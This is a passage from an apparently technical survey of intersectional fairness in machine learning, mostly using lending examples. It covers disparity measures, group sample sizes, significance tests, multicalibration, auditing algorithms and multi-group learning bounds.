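Kanubala and Valera tested the existing measures by simulating loan decisions for 10,000 people under each of five conditions: no bias, bias on one attribute, additive bias on two, bias through the interaction alone, and additive bias with an interaction. They calculated the size-weighted disparity and three measures based on ratios. All four were near zero without bias, higher for additive bias than for the interaction alone, and highest when both were present. They conclude that current measures respond mainly to additive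 disadvantage.

The evidence for that ranking is weak. The scores depend on how strong each bias is, and Kanubala and Valera set the strengths by hand, at 0.85 and 0.90 for the two additive effects and 2.00 for the interaction. Nothing shows that these settings are equally severe. The interaction term also affects only one of the four groups. If a bank approves 40% of older women and 80% of everyone else, women are 20 points behind men and older people are 20 points behind younger ones, so this is compounded discrimination by the paper's own definition. All four measures also rose steadily as the interaction became stronger, so they do detect it. The firmer finding is that the measures cannot distinguish the two kinds of disadvantage, because their definitions use only the groups' rates and sizes, not which groups share an attribute.

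Reporting the interaction separately would fill this gap, but the size of the interaction depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the example with approval rates of 72%, 48%, 48% and 32%, the marginal ratios fully explain the intersectional ones, yet the interaction in percentage points is 8. The law-school results are a real case where the two scales give opposite results. Among Black students who passed, the model's error rate was 2.7 points higher for men than for women, while among white students who passed the difference was 1.1 points. As a ratio, the men's rate was 1.7 times the women's among Black students and 3.9 times among white students. Being both Black and male therefore carries more disadvantage than the two attributes would predict separately when measured in points, but less when measured as a ratio.

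## Too many intersectional groups and too little data

Every measure of intersectional disparity requires a rate for each group. With two attributes, a bank can read these rates off a small table. With ten, it has more groups than anyone could inspect, too few people in most of them, and far more possible compromises between groups than it could try. These problems are separate, because a bank with unlimited data would know every group's risk exactly but still couldn't search all the compromises.

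### Counting the groups

Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups if each group is defined by all ten. The bank may also care about groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as women over 60 of any race. Each attribute then has three settings (yes, no or unspecified), which gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups after subtracting the case where every attribute is unspecified, which is the whole population.

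Attributes with m₁, …, mₖ values give (m₁ + 1) × … × (mₖ + 1) − 1 groups. The bank's two sexes and two age bands give 3 × 3 − 1 = 8, the four marginal and four intersectional groups from the first example. Many groups in a long list will be empty, since 1,000 applicants can fill at most 1,000 of the 1,024 full combinations.

### How many people a rate needs

Suppose a group's true approval rate is p and the bank has records on n of its members. The measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Keeping that margin to 5 points requires

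n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05².

The required sample is largest at p = 0.5, where n is 384.2, so the bank needs 385 people in each group. For a rate near 90%, it needs only 139. With 1,024 groups of equal size, 385 people in each makes a total of 394,240. Real groups differ widely in size. A group that makes up 0.4% of the data, like the smallest one in Martinez and colleagues' hospital records, reaches 385 members only when the dataset has 96,250 people. Equal opportunity requires even more data, because only people who would repay count towards the 385.

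In common datasets, intersectional groups quickly become too small to measure reliably. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) divided the Adult dataset by gender and by US or other nationality. The median group had 5,195 people and the smallest had 963. Adding race cut the median to 172 and the smallest group to 5. With five people and a true rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 44 percentage points.

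### A test that adapts to group size

Auditors often report a violation when a gap in approval rates exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10 percentage points. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) instead test whether chance could explain the gap between a group and everyone else. Their test starts from the numbers of people approved and refused within the group and outside it.

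If all four counts are at least 30, the test calculates a 95% interval for the gap,

(p − q) ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m ),

where p and n are the group's approval rate and size, and q and m are those of everyone else. It reports a violation if the interval excludes zero. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 older women and 630 of its 900 other applicants. The gap is −10 points and the interval runs from −20.1 to +0.1, so the test does not report a violation.

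The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a bank refuses everyone in a group of two, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula assigns no uncertainty to the group's rate. In one test on Adult, it gave a group of two girls an interval from −20.4 to −19.2 points. Ferrara and colleagues therefore switch to a Bayesian method when any of the four counts is below 30. They add one imaginary person to each count, draw many sets of true rates that are plausible given the totals, and keep the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. For the two girls, the Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points. For a group of 1,522 people, the two methods gave nearly the same interval.

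The same calculation gives the smallest gap that the test can detect in a group of a given size. If a bank refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals before the test reports a disadvantage. If it refuses 90% of applicants, a group with fewer than 35 members cannot produce a significant result even if the bank refuses all of them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls this smallest detectable gap the resolution limit of fairness.

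The Bayesian version can also report violations too readily. Suppose a bank refuses 10% of applicants, including the only member of one group. With one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal added, the interval for the group's approval rate ends at 84%, below the 90% of everyone else. The test therefore reports a violation, although a tenth of one-person groups would get this result by chance. Auditors who use the test on very small groups should check how often it raises false alarms at the bank's actual refusal rate.

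In large groups, by contrast, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 100,000 people in each group, a gap of half a percentage point is significant. A significance test can replace a fixed limit as a guard against chance differences, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

### Testing many groups at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in about one of every 20 fair comparisons. A bank that treated every group equally should still expect about 51 reported violations if it tested all 1,024 groups, and about 2,950 if it tested all 59,048. Ferrara and colleagues test each group at 5% without adjusting for the number of tests.

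The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 1,024 groups, a gap must then be about 4.06 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. Keeping the same margin of error then takes about 1,650 people per group instead of 385.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is milder. It sorts the m groups by p-value, from smallest to largest, where the p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large if the group were treated equally. It then finds the last group whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, where i is the group's position, and reports that group and all those before it. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the correction reports three violations, compared with four without any correction and one with Bonferroni.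 If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the reported violations are false alarms on average. Overlapping groups make the tests dependent, so the guarantee needs further conditions.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses this correction when counting violations of equal opportunity in models trained without regard to groups. On average, it found 61 violations among 221 groups on Adult, 27 among 35 on COMPAS, and fewer than one among 31 on German Credit. Many violations can therefore still be detected after the correction when the datasets are large enough or the gaps wide enough. The German Credit result is weak evidence that the model is fair, because large gaps in most of the groups could go undetected with half of a 1,000-person dataset.

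### Searching the compromises

Even with exact rates, the bank would have to find good compromises between the groups. One way to map a Pareto front is to train a classifier for every combination of group weights in steps of one tenth. This amounts to sharing out ten tenths among k groups. Picture ten counters in a row, with k − 1 dividers separating one group's share from the next. The number of combinations is the number of ways to choose the counters' places among the k + 9 positions:

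C(k + 9, 10) = (k + 9)! / (10! (k − 1)!).

| Groups | Combinations | Time at one minute per classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 286 | 5 hours |
| 8 | 19,448 | 13.5 days |
| 16 | 3,268,760 | 6.2 years |

The grid also gets coarser relative to the number of groups. With only ten tenths of weight to distribute among 16 groups, every combination gives at least six groups no weight, so none of the 3.3 million classifiers weights all groups equally. Smaller steps would fix this but would again multiply the number of combinations.

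Methods that adjust the weights during training avoid the grid. Diana and colleagues' minimax game needs at most about 34,700 rounds to reach a tolerance of one percentage point, even with 1,024 groups. But such a method returns a single compromise under one rule, and does not show a decision-maker what each group would lose under the alternatives.

### When almost nothing is dominated

Pareto dominance also becomes less useful as groups are added. Suppose two classifiers have unrelated results on m objectives, with no ties. The first is better on any one objective with probability 1/2, so it is better on all of them with probability 1/2ᵐ. The same is true of the second, so the chance that either dominates the other is

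2 × 1/2ᵐ = 1/2ᵐ⁻¹.

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) compared this reasoning with artificial problems that each had 1,024 possible solutions.

| Objectives | Chance that one of two random solutions dominates the other | Pareto-optimal share in the artificial problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | under 5% |
| 7 | 1 in 64 | about 50% |
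| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | over 99% |

Group risks are related in practice. A model with a programming error or a missing feature tends to be worse for every group, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation makes dominance more likely. Pareto optimality can therefore still remove bad models, but it helps much less in choosing between well-trained ones, where a gain for one group often comes with a loss for another.

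Sampling error hides much of the remaining dominance. Suppose one classifier errs on 20% of every group and another on 22%, and a bank tests each on separate samples of 100 people per group. The better classifier looks at least as good in every group about one time in five when there are four groups, but fewer than two times in a thousand when there are 16. With 16 groups, the worse classifier therefore nearly always survives the filter, because by chance its measured error is lower in at least one group.

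A bank can still use dominance as a final check, to see whether any other candidate is at least as good for every group as the one it means to adopt. But it first needs an ordering, such as minimax or a limit on each group's risk, to narrow the candidates. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) reaches the same conclusion for search algorithms, but warns that consistently favouring some objectives can make the search miss solutions that people would have preferred. Inspecting the trade-offs visually is impractical, since 16 groups would need 120 plots to show every pair.

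### Penalising only the disparities that data support

Small samples also distort training. If a group has five good payers in the training data, refusing one of them changes their approval rate by 20 percentage points. A method that penalises every measured gap between groups trains the model to reduce even the gaps that arose by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this fairness overfitting, and its method, SAFER, penalises only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

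For each group g, let d_g be the gap in approval rates between the good payers in the group and all other good payers, and let s_g be its estimated standard error. Leaving out some smoothing and one small term, SAFER minimises

L(h) + λ · (average over g of max(0, |d_g| − 1.96 s_g)),

where L is the prediction loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A 15-point gap with a standard error of 5 points adds 5.2 points to the average for its group. The same gap with a standard error of 10 points adds nothing.

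SAFER changes this formula so that the model can be trained in small steps. It replaces each approval with a smooth count, so an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.6 counts as 0.88 of an approval and one with 0.4 as 0.12. The usual standard error can shrink to almost nothing in tiny groups, so SAFER calculates s_g from a likelihood-ratio statistic, which compares how well separate rates and a shared rate fit the counts. It holds s_g fixed during each step because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by making a gap more uncertain instead of smaller. The small extra term applies to every group and still penalises gaps near the cut-off, where the main penalty fades.

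The Adult test used 4,522 people for training and 228 groups. The groups were defined by race, sex, age and nationality (US or other), and a group could leave some of these unspecified. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes this as about 20 training examples per group, five of them high earners. The figure of 20 is the number of people divided by the number of groups. Since each person belongs to 15 overlapping groups, the average group has about 300 members, though many are far smaller.

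Certified disparity is the average, over all groups, of the distance from zero to the nearer end of each group's 95% interval. The distance counts as zero if the interval includes zero. Under standard training, certified disparity was 2.01 points. For each method, the main comparison used the setting with the lowest log loss (cross-entropy) among those that at least halved certified disparity.

| Method on Adult | Log loss | Certified disparity |
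|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.3829 | 0.97 points |
| Penalty on every squared gap | 0.4106 | 0.93 points |
| FAIRRET, first version | 0.4272 | 0.97 points |
| FAIRRET, second version | 0.4618 | 0.85 points |

FAIRRET is an existing family of fairness penalties. Three other methods did not halve the disparity at any setting. SAFER's model typically assigned the true outcome a probability of about 68%, compared with 66% for the penalty on every gap and 63% for the weakest method in the table. SAFER also had the lowest log loss on four other datasets, but its lead over the penalty on every gap was less than 0.01 there. The measure favours SAFER somewhat, because it closely resembles what SAFER minimises and the other methods are not designed to optimise it.

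Most of the advantage on Adult probably comes from the smooth counts. The competing penalties in the table work on predicted probabilities, which can differ between groups even when decisions do not. Removing the smooth counts from SAFER raised its log loss at a very low disparity from about 0.43 to 0.57. Removing the significance cut-off made no difference on COMPAS and worsened results on Adult only at higher penalty strengths.

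The cut-off mattered most on German Credit, where there was almost no certified disparity to remove. SAFER's log loss stayed near 0.53 up to λ = 20 and rose only to 0.59 at λ = 100. Without the cut-off, the log loss was 0.53 at λ = 1, 0.60 at λ = 5 and 0.69 at λ = 20. A model that gave every applicant the same 70% chance of being a good risk would score 0.61, so at λ = 20 the unrestricted penalty had made the predictions worse than a constant guess. However, the same λ is a much stronger penalty without the cut-off. With a well-chosen strength, the penalty on every squared gap came within 0.001 of SAFER on this dataset. The experiment therefore shows that the cut-off protects a developer who sets the penalty too high, but not that other penalties must fail.

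### Real disparities in small groups

SAFER's main drawback is that a real disparity in a small group may be impossible to certify, in which case SAFER does almost nothing to correct it. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of group size, a group one-sixteenth the size of another needs a gap about four times as large before the penalty applies. In simulations with a true gap of 15 points, the test certified the gap in about 9% of groups with five good outcomes in the training data, 52% of those with 30, and 95% of those with 120.

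Small groups can still gain from corrections made for larger ones. In another simulation, SAFER reduced the average gap in groups with five to eight good outcomes by 7.1 points on new data. A penalty on every gap reduced it by 3.7 points, despite an apparent reduction of 9.0 points on the training data. Helping the large groups probably also helped the small ones because all the disadvantaged groups in this simulation had the same kind of disadvantage. A small group with a different kind of disadvantage might not benefit.

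*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating an uncertified group as unresolved and publishing its raw gap, its size and the smallest gap the data could have detected. Where people suspect harm in a group too small to test, it suggests examining how the system makes decisions and which features it uses. Lowering the confidence level would protect smaller groups too, but it would also mean reacting to more noise.

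### Borrowing, merging and dropping

A bank can also get more out of the data it has. Foulds and colleagues estimate each group's rate with a hierarchical logistic regression. For a group with attribute values s, the model is

γₛ ~ Normal(β · s + c, σ), with approval rate 1/(1 + e^(−γₛ)).

The term β · s + c predicts the group's rate from separate effects of sex, race and so on, which the model learns from everyone. The group's γₛ may differ from that prediction, and σ, also learned from the data, sets how far groups usually are from their predictions. The smaller the group, the more its estimate moves from its own records towards the prediction. As a rough example, suppose the prediction for older women is 40% and counts as much as 20 people. If a bank approved all five older women in its data, the estimate would be (5 + 8)/25 = 52%. If there were 200 older women and the bank approved them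 all, the estimate would be (200 + 8)/220 = 95%.

Foulds and colleagues tested the method by estimating differential fairness from 1% of each dataset and comparing the result with estimates from all the data. Differential fairness is the logarithm of the largest ratio between groups' rates. On Adult, the average error was 2.11 with raw counts, 0.74 with smoothed counts and 0.34 with the hierarchical model. An error of 2.11 means the ratio is wrong by a factor of about eight, and an error of 0.34 by a factor of 1.4. On COMPAS, the error fell less, from 0.54 to 0.39, and an ordinary Bayesian logistic regression did better, at 0.21. The reference value was the median estimate of all the models on the full data, so these figures partly measure how well the models agree.

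Borrowing works best when a group's disadvantage is roughly the sum of the disadvantages linked to each of its attributes. If a bank approves only younger men and older women, the model predicts the same approval rate for all four groups. It would pull the estimate for a small excluded group towards the average and make the exclusion look milder than it is. If many large groups also departed from the simple prediction, σ would grow and the pull would weaken. When there are few people, the method is least reliable for disadvantages that arise only from a combination of attributes.

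Merging small groups is simpler but loses more information. Foulds and colleagues themselves merged Native Americans into "other" on Adult, and Asians and Native Americans into "other" on COMPAS, because these categories had so few members. Suppose a bank approves 72 of 90 people in one group and none of ten in another. Merging them gives a more precise estimate, but the combined approval rate of 72% describes neither group and looks only slightly worse than a rate of 80% elsewhere.

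Some laws permit dropping small groups. This avoids misleading estimates, but it can hide the exclusion of everyone in those groups. Borrowing data from other groups still gives an estimate of a small group's rate and can show how uncertain it is. Borrowing is therefore better for an audit, provided the auditor also reports the raw counts, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from records of people outside the group.

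## Guarantees for many groups without listing them

A bank that records ten yes-or-no attributes has 59,048 groups if it counts every combination of values for one or more of them. It can describe all these groups by one rule, such as "any combination of values of these attributes", and search for the group that fares worst, without estimating a rate for each one. If the search is reliable and finds no group above a chosen limit, the limit holds for every group that fits the rule.

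### What the data can support

Measuring one group's approval rate to within 5 points takes up to 385 members of that group. A less ambitious target takes far fewer people. Suppose the bank wants to know what share of all applicants belong to each group and were approved, again to within 5 points. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, estimating M such shares at once with 95% confidence takes

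ln(40M) / (2 × 0.05²)

people. That is 738 people for one group and 2,935 for all 59,048. The number grows with the logarithm of M, and so roughly in proportion to the number of attributes.

The drawback is that allowing an error of 5 points matters little for a group with 30% of the applicants but makes the guarantee useless for a group with 1%. The size-weighted disparity of Kearns and colleagues has the same limitation, because its value for a group with 1% of the applicants can never exceed a cap of 0.01.

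### Auditing as a prediction problem

Even with enough data, finding the worst group may take too much computation. Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. Their auditor is a program that tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. If half of all applicants get a loan and some group has a size-weighted disparity of d, then guessing "approved" for its members and "refused" for everyone else, or the reverse, is right with probability 0.5 + 2d.

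If a bank approves all younger men and older women but nobody else, and the four groups defined by sex and age are the same size, d is 0.125 for younger men. Predicting that only younger men get loans is correct for 75% of applicants, while predicting from sex or age alone is correct for 50%. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group with a disparity.

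Auditing is therefore equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance, even if no available rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm solves this problem on every dataset, even if the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But ordinary methods such as logistic regression often find good rules in real data, so they can serve as auditors, though an unfair group may still exist when they find none.

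### A game between a learner and an auditor

To train a classifier with a limit on every group, Kearns and colleagues pair the auditor with a second program, the learner. Together they solve

min over D of the expected error, subject to Pr(g) · | rate_g(D) − rate(D) | ≤ γ for every describable group g,

where D is a random mixture of classifiers and γ is the cap. The rate can be the approval rate or the false-positive rate, which for a bank is the share of defaulters it approves. In the version they used for experiments, each round has four steps:

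1. The learner averages all the penalties from earlier rounds and trains the classifier with the lowest error plus average penalty.
2. The auditor takes the mixture of all earlier classifiers and searches for the group with the largest size-weighted disparity.
3. If that disparity is above γ, the auditor puts a fixed penalty on it. Otherwise it sets no penalty.
4. The new classifier and the new penalty join the record for the next round.

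Suppose older men are a quarter of the applicants, their approval rate is too low, and the average penalty on this has reached 1. Approving an older man now lowers the learner's loss by the equivalent of 0.75 of a mistake, and approving anyone else raises it by 0.25. If the classifier can use sex and age, the learner approves older men whose chance of repaying is above 12.5% and others only if theirs is above 62.5%. Without the penalty, both thresholds would be 50%. The next search may find that another group is now the worst, and the penalties shift again.

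A different version, which adds random noise to the learner's training, has a proven limit on the number of rounds. For 1,994 records, a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that limit is about 66 billion rounds. The practical version is proven to converge only in the long run. Both return a mixture of classifiers, as does the minimax game of Diana and colleagues.

Kearns and colleagues tested the practical version on 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The groups were all those definable by a weighted sum of 18 attributes, most of them racial, and linear regression served as both learner and auditor. Most runs had settled by 8,000 rounds. Varying the cap on disparity produced a Pareto front from a 21% error with no detected disparity to a 12% error with a size-weighted disparity of 0.025. A disparity of 0.025 could mean a 25-point gap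 in false-positive rates for a group whose low-crime communities make up 10% of the data. All these figures come from the training data, and the disparities include only those that linear regression could find.

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) extended the tests to four datasets. The algorithm again converged quickly and greatly reduced disparities with a mild loss of accuracy. Classifiers trained to be fair on each attribute separately still had substantial disparities between subgroups.

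### Exact search with mixed-integer optimisation

Němeček and colleagues replace the heuristic auditor with mixed-integer optimisation, in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such problems can prove that a solution is the best possible, though this may take a long time. Here the solver looks for the combination of attribute values that best separates approved from refused applicants. The separation it achieves is the *maximum subgroup discrepancy*,

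max over g of | Pr(g | Ŷ = 1) − Pr(g | Ŷ = 0) |.

This distance between the approved and the refused picks out the same group as the size-weighted disparity. The data needed to estimate it grow only linearly, whereas many other such distances need exponentially more.

Their training problem is

min over h of Σᵢ [ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ] / N(yᵢ), subject to disparity_g(h) ≤ γ for every group g.

Each mistake has weight 1/N(yᵢ), where N(yᵢ) is the number of people with the same true outcome, so the rarer and more common outcomes have equal total weight. Writing out the constraint for every group would be impractical, so the solver starts without these constraints. Whenever it finds a candidate classifier, a second search looks for a group above the cap. If the search finds one, the solver adds the constraint for that group alone and continues.

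Němeček and colleagues found that training needed very few constraints on five prediction tasks using California data from the American Community Survey. The task on public health coverage has 12 sensitive attributes and 56,008,799 groups, but training needed constraints on only about ten groups on average. No run on any task needed more than 47.

Each model was a linear classifier trained on 10,000 people within four hours, usually with a cap of 0.01 on the size-weighted gap in false-positive rates. The models met the cap almost exactly on the training data, mostly stayed below 1.5 times the cap on new data, and lost little accuracy. However, with 10,000 people and a cap of 0.01, a group with 100 or fewer people whose true label is negative cannot exceed the cap, no matter how the model treats it.

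The exact search can also be used to check the learner-auditor game. Given the same kind of groups, it consistently found larger disparities than GerryFair, the published program for the game, even when limited to five minutes. GerryFair can therefore miss unfairness in a classifier. On the health coverage task, GerryFair's own classifiers exceeded the disparity cap on their training data and were also less accurate. The exact method suits small, interpretable models, but its solvers scale too poorly for large neural networks.

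### Multicalibration

Limits on disparity can lead to levelling down, and the risk grows with the number of groups. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, warn that with a rich enough collection of groups, the only way to achieve parity may be to make trivial predictions or deliberately make worse predictions for some groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires accuracy for every group instead of equality between groups.

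A predictor is calibrated if 60% of the people to whom it gives a 60% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for every other prediction. It is multicalibrated if this holds, to within a tolerance α, inside every group of a chosen collection:

| v − E[Y | h(X) = v, X in S] | ≤ α for every group S and every prediction v.

The formal definition exempts a small part of each group from the requirement, because some predictions apply to too few of the group's members to check.

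Suppose a bank gives 800 applicants a 60% chance of repaying, 200 from each intersectional group. Their actual repayment rates are as follows.

| Predicted 60% | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Women | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| Both sexes | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The prediction is right on average for each marginal group and 15 points wrong for each intersectional one. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues corrects such errors by patching:

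1. Sort people by their current prediction, for instance into tenths.
2. Search for a group and a level of prediction where the average prediction and the actual rate differ by more than α.
3. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

If the algorithm finds older women first, it raises their prediction from 60% to 75%. The women still at 60% are all younger and repay 45% of the time, so the 60% prediction is now 15 points too high for women as a marginal group. A second patch lowers it to 45%. Because one patch can create an error in an overlapping group, the algorithm has to keep checking.

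The patching stops because every patch lowers the average squared error. Moving the prediction for some people from v to their true average q lowers their average squared error by (v − q)², which is 0.15² = 0.0225 for the older women. If they are 2% of all applicants, the overall error falls by 0.00045. The overall error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0. If each patch moves the predictions for at least 1% of people by at least 5 percentage points, it lowers the overall error by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 40,000 patches.

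Patching makes the model more complex as well as more accurate, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes. The bank must also store the patches and apply them, in order, to each new applicant, as the program in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) does. The algorithms also round predictions into bins again at every step, which *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) counts among the obstacles to useful post-processing.

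Finding a group to patch is in general as hard as auditing, for the same reason. But multicalibration itself never conflicts with accuracy, because the true probabilities are multicalibrated for any collection of groups that the features define. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error within 6α of the best model in any chosen set. This bound is informative for small tolerances, but not for α = 0.05, where 6α is 0.30. Predicting 50% for everybody is already within 0.25 of the true probabilities in squared error.

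Multicalibration does not equalise approval rates or error rates. If 80% of men and 60% of women repay, calibrated predictions reflect that difference. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that this is right in some settings. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering their predicted risk to equalise error rates would mislead them. The researchers accept that a further correction may be justified where past discrimination has shaped the outcomes. They also warn that multicalibration offers little protection to a community with few past loans, or one where the recorded features cannot distinguish people who will repay from those who won't.

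### Calibration errors as objectives

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, restate multicalibration as a problem with many objectives. For a yes-or-no outcome, every group S and every level of prediction v supply two:

0.5 ± 0.5 · E[ (h(X) − Y) · 1{h(X) in v, X in S} ],

where the last factor is 1 for members of S with a prediction at that level and 0 for everyone else. The plus sign penalises predictions that are too high, and the minus sign those that are too low. With 59,048 groups and ten levels, there are 1,180,960 objectives.

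The two objectives in each pair add up to 1, so the worst objective can't be below 0.5. With the true probabilities, every objective is exactly 0.5. The minimax solution therefore doesn't leave one group with a calibration error to benefit another. When the objectives are group risks and the class of models is limited, such a trade-off is often unavoidable.

This works only if the groups are functions of the features. In the example where 80% of older and 40% of younger applicants repay and all have the same features, a prediction of 60% is 20 points wrong for both groups. A bank that doesn't know its applicants' ages can't patch these errors.

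Haghtalab and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which an adversary puts weight on the objectives where the predictor does badly and the learner adjusts its predictions in response. They show that the known multicalibration algorithms differ only in how the two sides play. If both adjust gradually, the method needs the least data but returns a random mixture of predictors. If the adversary instead picks the objective where the predictor does worst in each round, one of the rounds yields a single good predictor.

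The single predictor is worth the extra data, because a mixture can be multicalibrated in only a very weak sense. Suppose half the applicants never repay and half always do. One predictor gives 0% to those who never repay and 50% to those who always do, while another gives them 50% and 100%. If the bank tosses a coin to choose between the predictors, half of the people who receive a 50% prediction repay, so the mixture is calibrated even though each predictor gives 50% to people whose outcome is certain.

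The objectives also weight errors by group size, so at a tolerance ε of 0.01, predictions for a group with 1% of the population can be wrong by any amount. Haghtalab and colleagues offer a stricter version whose tolerance shrinks with the square root of the group's share. Under this version, if everyone in that group has the same prediction, the prediction can be off by at most 10 percentage points. It needs 1/ε times as much data, which is 100 times as much when ε is 0.01.

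### As good as each group's own best model

Multi-group learning sets a different target for every group. Given a reference class H, such as all logistic regressions on certain features, Rothblum and Yona ask for one predictor f with

r_g(f) ≤ min over h in H of r_g(h) + ε for every group g.

The bank's predictor should serve women nearly as well as the best logistic regression for women, older people nearly as well as the best one for older people, and so on. If the groups don't overlap, the bank can use each group's best model. But an older woman belongs to three groups, whose best models may give different predictions for her.

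*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) solves this with an ordered list of rules. The algorithm starts with one model for everybody. It then looks for a group on which some model in H does clearly better than the current predictor, puts a rule for that group at the top of the list, and repeats. The final list might send women over 60 to model C, other women to model B and everyone else to model A. A new rule for all women could override an earlier one for older women. If that makes older women's predictions clearly worse, the algorithm finds that group again and adds another rule for it. Each new rule lowers the average loss, so the process ends.

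When groups compete, no model in the reference class can reach the ideal point. The list above can reach it because three logistic regressions joined by rules are not a logistic regression, so the list lies outside that class. The list also needs features that show who belongs to which group, so a lender that may not use sex in its decisions could not use it.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the reference class. Rothblum and Yona point out that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate could remove the features that define a group, or choose a class that contains only bad models for that group. The choice of loss matters too, because the target is always attainable when the loss is an average over people, but not always when it is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

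Tosh and Hsu also bound how far each group can fall short of its best model. The table shows what their formulas give, without the unknown constants, for 38,500 people, 59,048 groups that each contain at least 1% of those people, and 1,000 reference models. The shortfalls are on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1.

| Group's members in the sample | Ordered list | More complex random predictor | Every group has a perfect model |
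|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | over 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The bound for the ordered list is useless for the smallest groups. The list may do better on them in practice, but the theory does not guarantee it.

### Groups that no attribute describes

All these methods require features that identify the groups. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues drop this requirement in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (2021). The decision-maker sets only a minimum group size, ρ, as a share of the population, and the method looks for the Pareto-optimal classifier that minimises

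max over all groups g with Pr(g) ≥ ρ of r_g(h).

Since a group can be any set of people, the worst group consists of those with the highest losses. It is easy to find, but protecting it can raise the average loss. Suppose all applicants have the same features, 80% of them repay, and the loss is the squared error. If the bank protects every group with at least half the applicants, the worst group consists of all the defaulters (20% of applicants) and enough applicants who repay (30%) to reach half.

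| Minimum group size | Best prediction |
|---|---|
| 100% (standard training) | 80% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 40% or less | 50% |

The smaller the groups the bank protects, the less informative its predictions are, and at 40% they are completely uninformative. If the loss is the error rate, the method has no effect, because the worst group's risk is then the overall error rate divided by ρ, capped at 100%, so minimising the overall error rate also minimises the worst group's risk.

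Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, and nobody could identify that set beforehand. Kearns and colleagues cite this kind of problem as a reason to consider only groups that a simple rule can describe. Research on unrestricted groups has continued. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024), for example, reweights people during training to try to improve the worst case among groups above a minimum size.

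### How much data the guarantees need

In 2026 several papers settled how the data requirements grow. For multi-group learning, Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, gives an algorithm that needs about

(d_G + d_H) / ε²

people, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the reference models. The VC dimension measures how rich a class is, and for a finite class it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of members. Okoroafor also proves that no algorithm can need substantially less, even with unlimited computing power. The new algorithm reaches this limit using only a routine that minimises weighted average loss, although such a routine can itself be hard to provide.

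Here ε bounds each group's shortfall multiplied by the group's share of the population. To bring a group with 1% of the population within 5 percentage points of its best model, ε must be 0.0005, compared with 0.05 for the whole population. That takes 10,000 times as much data. Tosh and Hsu's bound for their random predictor depends instead on the number of group members, so it requires only about 100 times as much.

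Adding groups increases the error much less than shrinking them does. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that the error must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, even with only two reference models. Going from ten groups to 59,048 multiplies that factor by about 2.2.

Learning is faster when the reference class contains a perfect model for each group, though few lenders could expect one for any group. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) shows that, with such models, a group's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of its members in the sample, rather than to the square root of that number. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) tightens the bounds further for this case.

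Multicalibration needs more data when its error is summed over all levels of prediction than when it is the largest error at any one level. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that the number of people needed for the summed error grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε takes eight times as many people. The lower bound in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that more computation or randomised predictors would not avoid this growth, even for a small collection of groups.

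### When patching adds nothing

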